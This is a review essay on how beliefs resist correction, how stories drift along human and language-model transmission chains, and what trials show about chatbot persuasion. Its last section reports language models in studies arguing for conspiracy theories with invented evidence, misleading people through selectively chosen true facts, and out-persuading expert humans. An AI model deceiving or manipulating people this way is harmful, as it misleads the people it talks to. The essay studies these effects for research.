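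Later studies suggest that the effect is real but smaller than it first appeared. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false*, repeated the 1994 experiment online with 44 French speakers, who divided points among possible answers. Participants who had read the false report and its correction gave the false cause 21.7 of a possible 60 points, and those who had never read the false report gave it 15.8. The difference was 0.69 standard deviations, less than half the original 1.52, but because the sample was small, it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.08 to 1.29. Connor Desai and Reimers (2019) had found no difference in two similar experiments, but their comparison group also read about the paint and gas, in a report that the closet had not contained them. *Did he or didn't he?* pooled three experiments on impressions of people rather than events and found no conclusive evidence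 that retracted accusations still affect those impressions.

### Whether corrections backfire

A stronger claim is that correcting an error can make people believe it more. *When Corrections Fail* (2010), by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, made this "backfire effect" famous. Participants read mock news articles in which a politician made a misleading claim, and some versions included a correction. In one experiment, with 130 students, the article suggested that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion of 2003, and the correction cited an official report that it had not. About a third of conservatives who read the article without the correction agreed that Iraq had had the weapons, compared with nearly two thirds of those who read it with the correction.

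The statement they rated combined two claims, that Iraq had such weapons and that Saddam Hussein had hidden or destroyed them just before American troops arrived. A conservative who learned from the correction that nobody had found any weapons might well have considered the statement more plausible than before, because it explained why. In Gershman's terms, it supplied an auxiliary assumption that protected the core belief. The study also included few conservatives.

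Nyhan and Reifler's follow-up had mixed results. When they repeated the test with a simpler question, conservatives in general moved towards the correction. But a correction about whether tax cuts had raised government revenue backfired among conservatives. Another, about stem cell research, didn't change liberals' views but didn't backfire.

Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then looked for the backfire effect on a much larger scale. *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019) reports five experiments with more than 10,100 people and 52 political issues, chosen because backfire seemed likely on them. No correction reliably produced it. On average, people moved towards the facts even when the facts were unwelcome to their side. Nyhan wrote in 2021 that researchers and journalists had exaggerated the importance of the original finding. He thought the larger problem was that the benefits of corrections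 fade, or politicians and the media drown them out.

Another version of the claim is that corrections backfire through familiarity, because they have to mention the myth and readers may later recognise it but forget that it was false. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* traces the only clear demonstration to an unpublished study of a leaflet that listed myths and facts about the flu vaccine. After half an hour, readers misremembered many of the myths as facts. A 2017 study of vaccine myths also reported backfire, but Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023), in *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, failed to reproduce it. Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, tested people who first met a false claim in its correction. They found no backfire either immediately or a week later, though they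 saw mixed signs of it among people they had made sceptical of the correction.

Measurement error can also look like backfire. *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment* describes a 2020 review by Briony Swire-Thompson and colleagues, who pointed out that most studies reporting backfire had measured belief with a single question. Suppose a correction lowers everyone's belief by 10 points on a 100-point scale, but each rating contains random error with a standard deviation of 10. About 24% of people will then appear to have become more convinced.

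Two reviews that combine many studies give a better idea of how corrections usually affect beliefs. Nathan Walter and Sheila Murphy (2018) compared people who had received a correction with people who hadn't, and found an average difference equivalent to about 0.75 standard deviations. Walter and Riva Tukachinsky (2020) compared people who had read misinformation and its correction with people who had never seen the misinformation, and found a remaining difference of about 0.1. The reviews cover different studies, so dividing one number by the other would be misleading. Together, though, they indicate that people generally change their beliefs substantially after a correction but keep a little of the old belief.

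This weakens the claim that official denials increase belief in chemtrails. A few believers may take a denial as confirmation, but there is little reason to expect that denials usually create more believers.

### What loosens a belief

If people hold on to a belief because they have only thought of reasons for it, making them think of reasons against it should help. Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested this in *Considering the Opposite* (1984). Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. In earlier research, people on each side had rated the study they agreed with as better done and said they had become more certain of their position.

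Lord and colleagues told some participants to be as objective and unbiased as possible, like a judge or juror, but this did little to reduce their bias. They told others to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if its results had supported the other side. These participants no longer favoured the study that supported their own view, and the two sides no longer moved further apart. People who want to be fair may think they already are, whereas the second instruction gives them a specific check to carry out.

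Craig Anderson used a similar approach on the firefighter beliefs in 1982. Participants who explained how the opposite relationship might be true held on less to the belief they had formed from the fictitious files. Asking people to explain the opposite seems to work better than asking them to disregard the evidence, perhaps for the same reason that a correction about the fire works better when it offers petrol-soaked rags as another cause than when it only says the closet was empty.

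Warning people in advance also helps. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) found that people relied less on retracted information if the researchers had first described the continued influence effect to them. A general reminder that the media don't always check their facts was less effective. Combining the specific warning with a replacement cause reduced people's reliance on the retracted information further, but didn't eliminate it.

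Inoculation goes further than a warning. The psychologist William McGuire developed it in the early 1960s by analogy with vaccines. He gave people weak arguments against something they had never heard anyone question, such as the value of brushing one's teeth after every meal, together with replies to those arguments. They later resisted a stronger attack better than people who had read only arguments in favour. Modern versions use short videos or games to teach people common techniques of manipulation, such as false dilemmas or fake experts, before they meet examples. (Researchers have since tried warnings on AI agents too.)

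Chang Lu and colleagues (2023) combined 42 studies with about 42,500 participants and found that people rated misinformation as 0.36 standard deviations less credible after inoculation, and true information as 0.20 standard deviations more credible. They found no clear effect on people's willingness to share misinformation, so the evidence that inoculation limits the spread of misinformation is weaker than the evidence that it changes people's judgements.

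Some psychologists have doubted whether inoculation improves judgement at all, because someone who becomes suspicious of everything will reject more true headlines as well as more false ones. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham (2023) reanalysed studies of inoculation games and concluded that the games had mostly made people more suspicious in general. But in a newer meta-analysis of 33 experiments with about 37,000 participants, Almog Simchon and colleagues (2025) found that inoculation makes people better at telling reliable from unreliable news without making them more suspicious overall. Their conclusion is probably the better one for now because it rests on much more data, though most of these experiments test people soon after the training. In longer experiments by Rakoen Maertens and colleagues (2025), the effects of texts and videos could last about a month, while those of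 games faded sooner unless people had a reminder.

Inoculation does not require the protected belief to be true. The built-in answers to critics that Boudry and Braeckman described could inoculate a group's members in the same way.

### From paint cans to convictions

Most of these experiments, often deliberately, use beliefs that participants acquired a few minutes earlier and had no reason to care about. *Fluid intelligence but not need for cognition is associated with attitude change* used a form of flexible working hours as its topic, on the assumption that participants would know little about it and have no strong opinions. This choice excludes prior knowledge and loyalty, two of the main things that might make a cherished belief hard to change.

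The few direct tests do not clearly show that cherished beliefs are harder to correct than other beliefs. Ullrich Ecker and colleagues (2014) gave Australians with more and less racial prejudice a news report about a robbery that mentioned an Aboriginal suspect, and later withdrew that detail. The more prejudiced readers made more use of the detail, but the correction worked about equally well for both groups.

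Correcting a factual belief can also leave a more important belief unchanged. During the 2016 American presidential campaign, Nyhan, Porter, Reifler and Wood corrected Donald Trump's claims about rising crime. His supporters' beliefs about crime became more accurate, but their opinion of him stayed the same. Whether the correction counts as a success depends on whether researchers measure beliefs about crime or support for Trump. The supporters' response was consistent, since few of them can have backed him because of one statistic.

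Evidence in real life also rarely disappears all at once. The students in the firefighter experiment lost all the evidence they had been given, whereas someone who has believed in chemtrails for ten years has photographs, websites and many conversations to draw on. Discrediting one of these removes only a small part of the support for the belief. To tell whether such a person is being stubborn, a researcher would need to know all their evidence and how much each piece should count. This was easy in the firefighter experiment because the experimenters had invented the evidence themselves.

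The participants in these experiments also worked alone. Outside the laboratory, a person who has accepted a correction may soon hear the old story again from a friend who never saw the correction and who leaves out the part that was wrong.

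## Experiments in which stories and beliefs are passed along chains

A transmission chain reproduces this kind of retelling in the laboratory. The first participant reads a story and writes it out from memory, the second does the same with that version, and so on. Researchers keep every version, so they can see exactly where a detail changed, which they can seldom do with a real rumour. They can also start several chains from different versions and see whether the differences last. Lasting differences would be evidence for copying over reconstruction.

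### The War of the Ghosts

Bartlett began his experiments on remembering at Cambridge around the time of the First World War. His best-known material was "The War of the Ghosts", a tale that the anthropologist Franz Boas had heard from one of the last speakers of Kathlamet, a Native American language. Two young men go to a river to hunt seals and meet a canoe full of warriors, who invite them to join a raid. One refuses because he might be killed and his relatives don't know where he is. The other goes, and during the battle a warrior says that the young man has been hit, but he feels nothing and decides that his companions are ghosts. He goes home and tells everyone what happened. At sunrise something black comes out of his mouth and he dies.

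Bartlett picked the tale because its events don't follow one another as his educated British participants would expect. Wagoner (2015) points out in *Qualitative Experiments in Psychology* that the tale had already become more British before they read it. Boas had smoothed the translation, and Bartlett had removed some indelicate details, such as blood coming out of a man's anus.

Some of Bartlett's participants recalled the tale several times, a method he called repeated reproduction. They read it twice, wrote it out after about 15 minutes, and wrote it out again after longer and longer gaps, in one case ten years. In the typical changes Wagoner describes, hunting seals became fishing, canoes became boats, and place names changed and later disappeared. One participant couldn't understand how a wounded man could feel nothing until he decided that "Ghosts" must be the name of a clan. Others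 took the black thing to be the man's dying breath, or his soul. People made the biggest changes in their first version, and their later versions kept to its outline.

Bartlett also passed the tale along chains of people, a method he called serial reproduction. In *Experiments on Remembering* (1995), a reprinted chapter of his 1932 book, he explains that a rumour or story reaches its final form in a group through the successive reactions of many people, and that he wanted to study the combined effect of their changes. In one of his chains, the ghosts had gone by the tenth version, which describes an ordinary fight. A man is wounded and dies, and his friend stays behind because he has an old mother to support. The friend in the original also worried about his relatives, but somebody in the chain had replaced that detail with a dependent mother, an excuse that an English reader would find more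 familiar.

Bartlett published examples rather than averages. In *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?*, Bergman and Roediger (1999) reported that every earlier attempt to reproduce his results with repeated recall had failed. They followed his procedure more closely, testing participants after 15 minutes, a week and six months. Participants remembered less each time, and distortions made up a growing share of what they did remember, as Bartlett had claimed.

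Chains lose information more reliably than individuals do. *Bartlett revisited* compared repeated recall by one person with recall passed along a chain, using lists of related words. The number of correct words stayed constant when one person recalled the list repeatedly, but fell markedly along chains. Someone who forgets a word on one attempt may remember it on the next, but a word lost from a chain returns only if a later member guesses it.

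Ost and Costall (2002), in *Misremembering Bartlett*, argue that Bartlett's theory doesn't imply that memory is always unreliable, although his work is popularly summarized that way. If people rebuild a story from their schemas, they should change the parts that don't fit and keep the parts that do. *The serial reproduction of an urban myth* tested this prediction with the Vanishing Hitchhiker, a modern legend about a passenger who disappears from a car and turns out to be a ghost. Over five retellings, participants preserved the legend better than Bartlett's story, "The War of the Ghosts". Both stories involve ghosts, so the supernatural alone can't explain why Bartlett's changed so much. The two differ in many other ways, though, and a legend that thousands of people have already retold has probably lost whatever was hard to remember. Participants also recalled stories better for a strict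 audience than for a lenient one, so some of the changes in chains come from how careful people think they need to be.

### Details that fit a stereotype

A single foreign folk tale can't show which details survive because they fit what people expect. For a better-controlled test, the Australian psychologist Yoshihisa Kashima wrote a story about a man and a woman in which some details matched gender stereotypes and others contradicted them. He passed it along chains of five people and reported the results in *Maintaining Cultural Stereotypes in the Serial Reproduction of Narratives* (2000).

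Details that contradicted the stereotype survived better at the start of the chains, perhaps because they were surprising, but stereotypical details survived better by the end. If the experiment had stopped after one reader, it would have seemed to show that stories weaken stereotypes, even though the full chains preserved them.

In later experiments, Anthony Lyons and Kashima (2003) found that people favoured stereotypical details mostly when they believed their audience shared the stereotype, so faulty memory may not be the main reason these details survive. Speakers may leave out a surprising detail they remember because it would need explaining. If so, a stereotype could pass along a chain of people who don't particularly believe it, each assuming the next one does.

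### How a chain forgets its first message

In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning with Bayesian Agents* (2007), the psychologists Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish modelled such chains mathematically as iterated learning, in which each person learns from someone who learned in the same way. Every learner in the model starts with the same prior probabilities, which are how likely each possible belief seems before any evidence. The learner receives evidence from the previous person, revises these probabilities by Bayes' rule, adopts one belief at random in proportion to its revised probability, and produces evidence for the next person. Griffiths and Kalish proved that, as long as every belief can lead to every other, the chance that a learner holds a given belief approaches its prior probability as the chain gets longer, whatever the first message was.

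Suppose a flood closes a factory, but before hearing anything about it, everyone in town would put the chance that fraud closed it at 80% and the chance that a flood did at 20%. The first speaker knows about the flood. Each later person hears one remark from the person before, and that remark matches the speaker's belief 90% of the time.

The next person will probably hear "flood". They then weigh 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for fraud against 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for the flood, which makes fraud 31% likely. If the speaker is misleading and they hear "fraud", they weigh 0.72 against 0.02, which makes fraud 97% likely. Their overall chance of coming to believe in fraud is therefore 0.9 × 31% + 0.1 × 97%, or about 37%. For somebody who learns from a believer in fraud, the chance is 91%.

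| Learners so far | Chance of believing in fraud, if the first speaker believed in the flood | Chance of believing in fraud, if the first speaker believed in fraud |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 37% | 91% |
| 2 | 57% | 86% |
| 3 | 68% | 83% |
| 5 | 77% | 81% |
| 10 | 80% | 80% |

The chain settles where losses and gains balance, as with the ghost that appears at midnight. Although the first speaker was right and nobody in the chain reasoned badly, what the first speaker knew makes no practical difference by the tenth learner. Clearer speech delays this but doesn't prevent it. If remarks match the speaker's belief 99% of the time, belief in fraud reaches only 14% after three learners, but it still ends at 80%.

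The result depends on how people choose what to believe. If everyone adopted whichever belief seemed more probable, they would believe whatever remark they heard, because fraud would be only 31% likely after hearing "flood". The chain would then end at 50%, and the town's suspicion of fraud would have no effect. But if the prior for fraud were 95%, fraud would still be 68% likely after hearing "flood", so nobody would accept the true story. The theorem also assumes that learners get no evidence except from the previous person. Somebody who walked past the factory and saw the mud would reintroduce the true story.

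Kalish, Griffiths and Stephan Lewandowsky tested the prediction in *Iterated Learning* (2007). Participants learned how the length of one bar on a screen determined the length of a second bar, then predicted the second bar's length for new examples. Their predictions became the training examples for the next participant. Some chains began with a rising straight line, in which a longer first bar went with a longer second bar. Others began with a falling line, a U-shaped curve or random pairs.

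Within nine learners, the U-shaped and random patterns had become straight lines, and most chains ended with a rising one. Earlier experiments had shown that people find rising lines the easiest relationship to learn, so the evidence for this bias was independent of the chains' results. The experiment supports the main prediction, that a shared bias overcomes different starting points. It is weaker evidence for the exact rule by which people choose, because several rules with the same bias would produce much the same lines.

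This experiment is also closer to a test of belief than the folk tales are, because participants gave their own best predictions rather than retelling someone else's story.

### Chains of language models

A language model in a chain is given the whole previous text, so it doesn't lose details through forgetting, as Bartlett's participants did. Any changes come from how the model rewrites text and from its instructions.

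Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield (2023) gave an early version of ChatGPT material from five earlier experiments on people. In short chains, the model favoured much the same content as people had, including negative or threatening details and details that fitted gender stereotypes. Acerbi and Stubbersfield suggested that such content is common in the text the model was trained on.

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran longer chains and measured how strongly they converged. They passed each of 20 human-written texts through 50 steps, using six models and three tasks. The tasks were to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, write a new text inspired by it, or continue it. At each step the researchers measured the text's length, difficulty, positivity and toxicity (how rude or disrespectful it was).

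They then fitted a line to predict a property's value at the end of a chain from its value at the start. A slope of 1 would mean that the texts had kept all their differences, and a slope of 0 that they had all ended at the same value. The strength of the attractor is 1 minus the slope, so it runs from 0 for no convergence to 1 for complete convergence. Its position is the starting value that the line predicts will stay the same. In the factory example, the chains stand at 68% and 83% after three learners, so the original gap of 100 points has shrunk to 15. The slope is 0.15, the strength is 0.85, and the position is 80%.

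Perez and colleagues found that attractors were stronger in more open-ended tasks, and stronger for toxicity than for length. Texts after many steps often differed from those after one step, so testing a model on a single reply can miss where a chain of replies will lead. Fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) could change both the strength and the position of an attractor.

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, used a newer model, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, and had people judge the results. They ran 100 chains of 100 steps each from every starting text. At each step, a fresh copy of the model received the text with an instruction to share the important parts with the next AI agent. A last step prepared the text for a human reader.

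One text was a 195-word news story about a city's plan to renovate three libraries. It shrank to around 50 words and kept about nine of the 26 details the researchers tracked, with most of the losses in the first 20 steps. The name of the city always survived and the budget usually did, but quotations and expressions of doubt tended to disappear within about three steps.

Another test used ten texts that gave the same facts about artificial sweeteners with different degrees of confidence, from very tentative to "mathematical fact". At the start, they ranged from 2.4 to 7.2 on a ten-point scale of assertiveness. By the end, their averages were all around 4.4, within 0.6 points of each other. The tentative texts had become more assertive and the assertive ones more tentative, which is what a strong attractor should produce. Loss of detail alone would not have moved them in opposite directions.

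The last step could change a message more than the hundred before it. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote an anxious social media post about moving to a new job, and 96% of its versions were still mainly anxious after 100 steps. When the model rewrote those versions for a human reader, only 27% remained mainly anxious, and more than half became mainly hopeful. (Another AI model classified the emotions.) As in Lyons and Kashima's experiments, the message changed because of its intended audience, even though the storyteller remembered it correctly.

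About 200 people took part in the tests for each kind of text, reading either originals or versions from the end of a chain. Those who read the original library story answered 81% of factual questions correctly, compared with 42% for those who read a relayed version. The difference was mostly due to information missing from the relayed versions. Almost nobody who read one could say how many jobs the project would create or who had voted against it, because these versions usually left out both details.

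Readers found the relayed sweetener texts more credible than the originals and were more willing to share them. On a seven-point scale, the average credibility rating rose from 3.8 to 4.4 for the tentative text and from 3.4 to 4.3 for the assertive one. But the researchers had deliberately written the originals to sound too timid or too sure, so any competent editor might have improved them as much. The study had no human editors for comparison.

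The relayed texts changed what readers knew but didn't measurably change their opinions on policy. Support for the library project was about the same in both groups, as was support for letting a controversial speaker appear at a university. People who had read the relayed arguments about the speaker were less confident in their opinion and thought the text was much less balanced.

Some of these effects come from the instructions, since a model told to share "the important parts" a hundred times will shorten the text. The experiment also used only one model. Few real messages pass through 100 models, but the text began losing doubts and quotations almost at once.

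Ghafouri and Ferrara's hopeful rewrites seem to contradict Acerbi and Stubbersfield's finding that ChatGPT favoured negative content. The two studies used different models, texts and instructions, so it is unclear which of these caused the different results. If fine-tuning can move an attractor, there is no reason to expect every generation of models to drift in the same direction, or in the direction that people do.

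### People and models in the same chain

The theorem assumes that everyone in the chain has the same prior. People and language models may have different priors, so this assumption may not hold for chains that include both.

*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied such chains with short stories. Each story went through a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. A different person or a fresh copy of GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, handled each stage. The researchers measured diversity by how much stories from separate chains differed when they began from the same writing prompt.

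Readers rated stories written by AI alone as more creative than those written by people alone (5.1 versus 4.4 on a seven-point scale). But the AI stories were much more alike, with a diversity score of 0.19 versus 0.53. Two AI chains with no contact between them both produced a story about a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for the daughter he has lost. A reader who found both stories online might reasonably assume that one had copied the other.

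Li and colleagues also gave people a single role in chains that AI otherwise ran. The table gives the diversity of the final stories.

| Role given to people | Diversity of the final stories |
|---|---|
| Revising the story | 0.40 |
| Planning the story | 0.36 |
| Writing the draft | 0.28 |
| Reviewing the drafts | 0.21 |

Human revisers worked last, so no model could undo their changes. Drafts written by people were at first about as varied as drafts a model had written from a person's plan, but they lost more of this variety as models revised them. Reviewers made little difference, and Li and colleagues observed that the AI revisers seldom followed the reviewers' suggestions. Models seem to keep an unusual plot if the plan calls for one, but they soon replace an unusual way of telling a story with their own.

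Li and colleagues found that when revising, people more often removed parts of the plot or gave them a new purpose, while the models mostly reworded what was there. An AI model also did this coding, so the finding is less certain than the diversity scores. Drafts also converged in the chains without any AI, where diversity fell by 0.11 between the first draft and the last. One draft departed from the prompt by describing a young man asleep on a bench, and the next writer turned him into an AI waking up, as the prompt had asked.

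*The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025), an earlier experiment, found a larger benefit from mixing people and AI. Its mixed networks started out no more diverse than networks of people alone but ended up with the most diverse stories of all, whereas Li and colleagues' mixed chains never became as varied as their human ones. Both results may be right, because the experiments organised the writing differently and Li and colleagues gave people only one kind of task in each mixed chain. Two kinds of writer with different habits could keep each other from settling on either one's favourite story, provided that neither does nearly all the work.

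Participants in these experiments were trying to be creative, which gave them a reason to change what they received. The results are therefore weak evidence of how accurately people and models would pass on a news report.

### From a chain to a conversation

Together, the chains suggest that people and models reconstruct what they pass on rather than copy it faithfully. Very different starting points led to nearly the same rising line, and to nearly the same level of confidence about sweeteners, as we would expect if the people or models reshaped the material into a form that comes naturally to them. The strongest evidence is the appearance of new details that fit expectations, such as the dependent mother. Lost details are weaker evidence, since careless copying would lose them too.

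Bartlett knew that his method exaggerated some of these changes. He wrote that experimental conditions "very greatly favour abbreviation", in a passage that Ost and Costall quote. But he also thought that participants take more care in an experiment than in daily life, which would make his chains more accurate than real ones. In his 1923 book *Psychology and Primitive Culture*, he noted that stories often change very little within a group, even if they change when they pass to another group.

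One reason could be that members of a group hear the same story many times and from several people, so a majority can preserve a detail that others leave out, as in Henrich and Boyd's argument about conformity. In a standard chain, people can't hear the story repeatedly or choose whom to hear it from, so a detail that one person omits is usually lost permanently.

Nobody in these chains tries to persuade anyone or contradicts the story, so the experiments also can't show whether a belief that survives retelling would survive criticism. Bartlett conceded that writing out a story one has read is very different from telling it to listeners. A listener who hears that the library project will go over budget can ask who said so. In the AI chains, the retellings had usually stopped mentioning the councilman who said it long before the end.

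## Randomised trials of AI persuasion

In these trials, unlike in the chains, a chatbot tries to change a person's mind and the person can argue back. Nearly all measure how much the person's opinion changes that day. Fewer measure how much of that change remains weeks or months later, and only a handful test whether the new opinion survives a counterargument, changes related beliefs or spreads to other people.

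### Conspiracy believers and counterevidence

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand studied people who seemed especially likely to resist correction. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it, and a chatbot then argued against those reasons. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the reduction was still there two months later.

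A later study by the same team, *Just the Facts*, looked for the cause. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, report that the effect disappeared when the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people without presenting counterevidence. Believers therefore needed facts and alternative explanations that addressed their own reasons, not just a polite and attentive partner. Similarly, readers of the warehouse story kept blaming the paint until they learned of another cause, the petrol-soaked rags.

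This one-fifth reduction in belief counts against the idea that conspiracy theories are completely self-sealing, because a believer who took every refutation as further proof would not have become less confident. But the reduction is modest, and a firm believer would still think the theory more likely to be true than false.

### The same method in reverse

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tests whether counterevidence works because it is true or only because it sounds convincing. Each of the 3,996 American participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating it between 25 and 75 out of 100. The researchers randomly assigned a language model to argue for or against the theory. In every version except the one marked in the table, they told the model that it could invent evidence.

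| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false, yet models free to lie promoted them about as well as they refuted them. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was the exception, because it usually argued against the theory even when the researchers told it to promote the theory. Those conversations lowered belief by 14 points.

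In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it, a difference that the average does not show. Costello and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage when people change their minds drastically. But participants started at 55 on average, which left them more room to fall than to rise, and nobody who began above 60 could have risen by 40 points.

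The researchers then tried to reverse the persuasion. If participants had heard the case for a theory, the researchers told them that the model might have used false information. A new copy of GPT-4o, given the whole conversation, then rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. In the second, one participant began 49% sure that the government sprays chemtrails to control people's behaviour. That rose to 99% after GPT-4o supported the claim with invented evidence, and fell to 10% after the correction.

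Beliefs that a chatbot has just raised are therefore easy to lower, but the correction may not have removed the whole effect. In the first experiment, people who heard only the case against their theory ended 12.1 points below where they started, about twice the drop among people who heard the case for it and then the correction. In the second experiment, the two drops were 12.9 and 3.2 points. This gap looks like the small effect that psychologists usually find remaining after a correction. However, the correction addressed particular false claims rather than the whole theory, so it may have been a weaker argument.

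The conditions also favoured correction. Participants had held the belief for only a few minutes, and the researchers had just admitted that the chatbot might have misled them. Outside a trial, someone might hold the belief for months, meet others who share it, and never receive a list of what the chatbot got wrong.

### Misleading people with accurate facts

Instructing GPT-4o to be accurate made it about two thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories but hardly affected how well it debunked them. Some of the reduction came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which it failed to argue for the theory as the researchers had asked, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. When it did argue for the theory, it was 64% as effective as ordinary GPT-4o without the instruction.

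The model produced that remaining effect even though the fact-check rated only 5.9% of its claims supporting the theories as false. It chose suggestive facts and left out the context that would have explained them, which Costello and colleagues call paltering. Chandra and colleagues' simulated chatbot misled people in the same way when it could select facts but not invent them. People who check a chatbot's statements one at a time will miss this selective use of facts, because each statement is accurate.

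The newer models differed far more in honesty than in persuasiveness. When the researchers asked them to argue for a conspiracy theory, 41% of Claude Opus 4.6's supporting claims were false, compared with 82% for Grok 4 and 89% for Gemini 3 Pro. Of these three, Claude raised belief in the theory the most. For GPT-5.2, 3.6% of supporting claims were false, so a developer can evidently build a capable model that mostly refuses to argue for conspiracy theories.

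### Against debaters and canvassers

Trials on political opinions have been larger. In one, which *Nature* published in 2025, more than 2,000 Americans chatted for about six minutes with a bot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* reports that the pro-Harris bot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That is about four times the average effect of adverts from the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. Harris supporters who talked to the pro-Trump bot moved just over two points, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs?* Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that the shifts reached ten points in Canada and Poland.

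The comparison with adverts doesn't account for how much attention each one takes. An advert that moves people by one point in half a minute has a larger effect per minute than a six-minute chat that moves them by four. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, a 2026 study, has the same problem because it compared videos of 30 to 60 seconds with chats that could last more than eight minutes.

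Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with humans more fairly, because their human persuaders also held conversations. Across four experiments, 6,923 participants had 18,978 text conversations without knowing whether their partner was a person or a machine. In the first three experiments, the persuader argued for a position on a British policy, and the researchers compared the change in opinion with the change after a chat on a neutral topic.

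| Persuader | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, had about eight paid hours to prepare, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked up what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They then made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but were not clearly more persuasive.

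The AI's replies normally averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, give or take 1.7 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the reason is information density, the number of checkable claims that a persuader fits into a conversation. The AI made about 37 such claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%, so false claims seem to have helped too. How strongly participants felt that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what they had read was false.

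This is good evidence that the volume of material matters, but weaker evidence that the claims themselves persuade people. The slower AI also wrote less and gave people more time to think, and 13 averages can't separate the effects of these changes. If claims do matter, each one may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to contain the one argument that a particular person finds convincing, or people may take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case.

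An earlier experiment suggests that much of the effect doesn't depend on conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), also led by Hackenburg, compared chats with a 200-word message written by the same model. The chats with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive, so the message alone achieved about 70% of their effect.

In the fourth of the 2026 experiments, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity increased the average gift by about 7p, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21p. The canvassers could only type, though, and might have done better if participants had been able to see and hear them.

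### What remains after months

Several teams have questioned their participants again to see whether the effects lasted. *Levers* found that 36% to 42% of the effect on British participants remained after a month. (Vanguard quotes Rand's rounder figures of a half for Britain and a third for the United States.) In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), an effect on opinions about immigration shrank from 0.363 scale points to 0.206 after five weeks. Hackenburg and colleagues waited longest, asking people from their first three experiments for their opinions again in September 2026, between five and ten months after the conversations.

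| Trial | Subject | Interval | Share of the effect that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello, Pennycook and Rand | Conspiracy theories | 2 months | Nearly all |
| *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks* | Immigration | 5 weeks | 57% |
| *Levers* | British policies | 1 month | 36–42% |
| *Nature* study, as Vanguard reports it | US presidential candidates | 1 month | About a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | British policies | 10 months (median) | 14% |

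In the last of these, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The margin of error runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points, so anywhere from about 3% to 26% of the original effect could have remained. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers also detected no effect on a new decision about donating, four and a half months after the first.

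The effect on people's opinions seems to fade quickly at first and then more slowly. If it shrank by 60% every month, only about 0.01% of it would be left after ten months. A remaining 14% would make sense if a few people had changed their minds for good while most drifted back, although averages from different trials can't confirm this.

Changes in conspiracy beliefs lasted much better than changes in policy opinions. One possible reason is that people keep hearing arguments about immigration or taxes, while few come across new arguments about the moon landings. Another is that when a chatbot explains away the particular evidence someone relies on, it changes something more specific than a general preference. No trial has directly compared the two kinds of belief over the same period.

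Of the 4,055 people in Hackenburg and colleagues' first three experiments, 2,782 answered the follow-up. If people who had stayed persuaded were more likely to return, the 14% figure would be too high. People who had talked to the AI returned at the same rate as those who had talked to humans, and the AI's advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for the missing answers. The comparison between AI and humans is therefore more reliable than the estimate of how much persuasion lasted. The researchers had also preregistered only the original experiments, not the follow-up.

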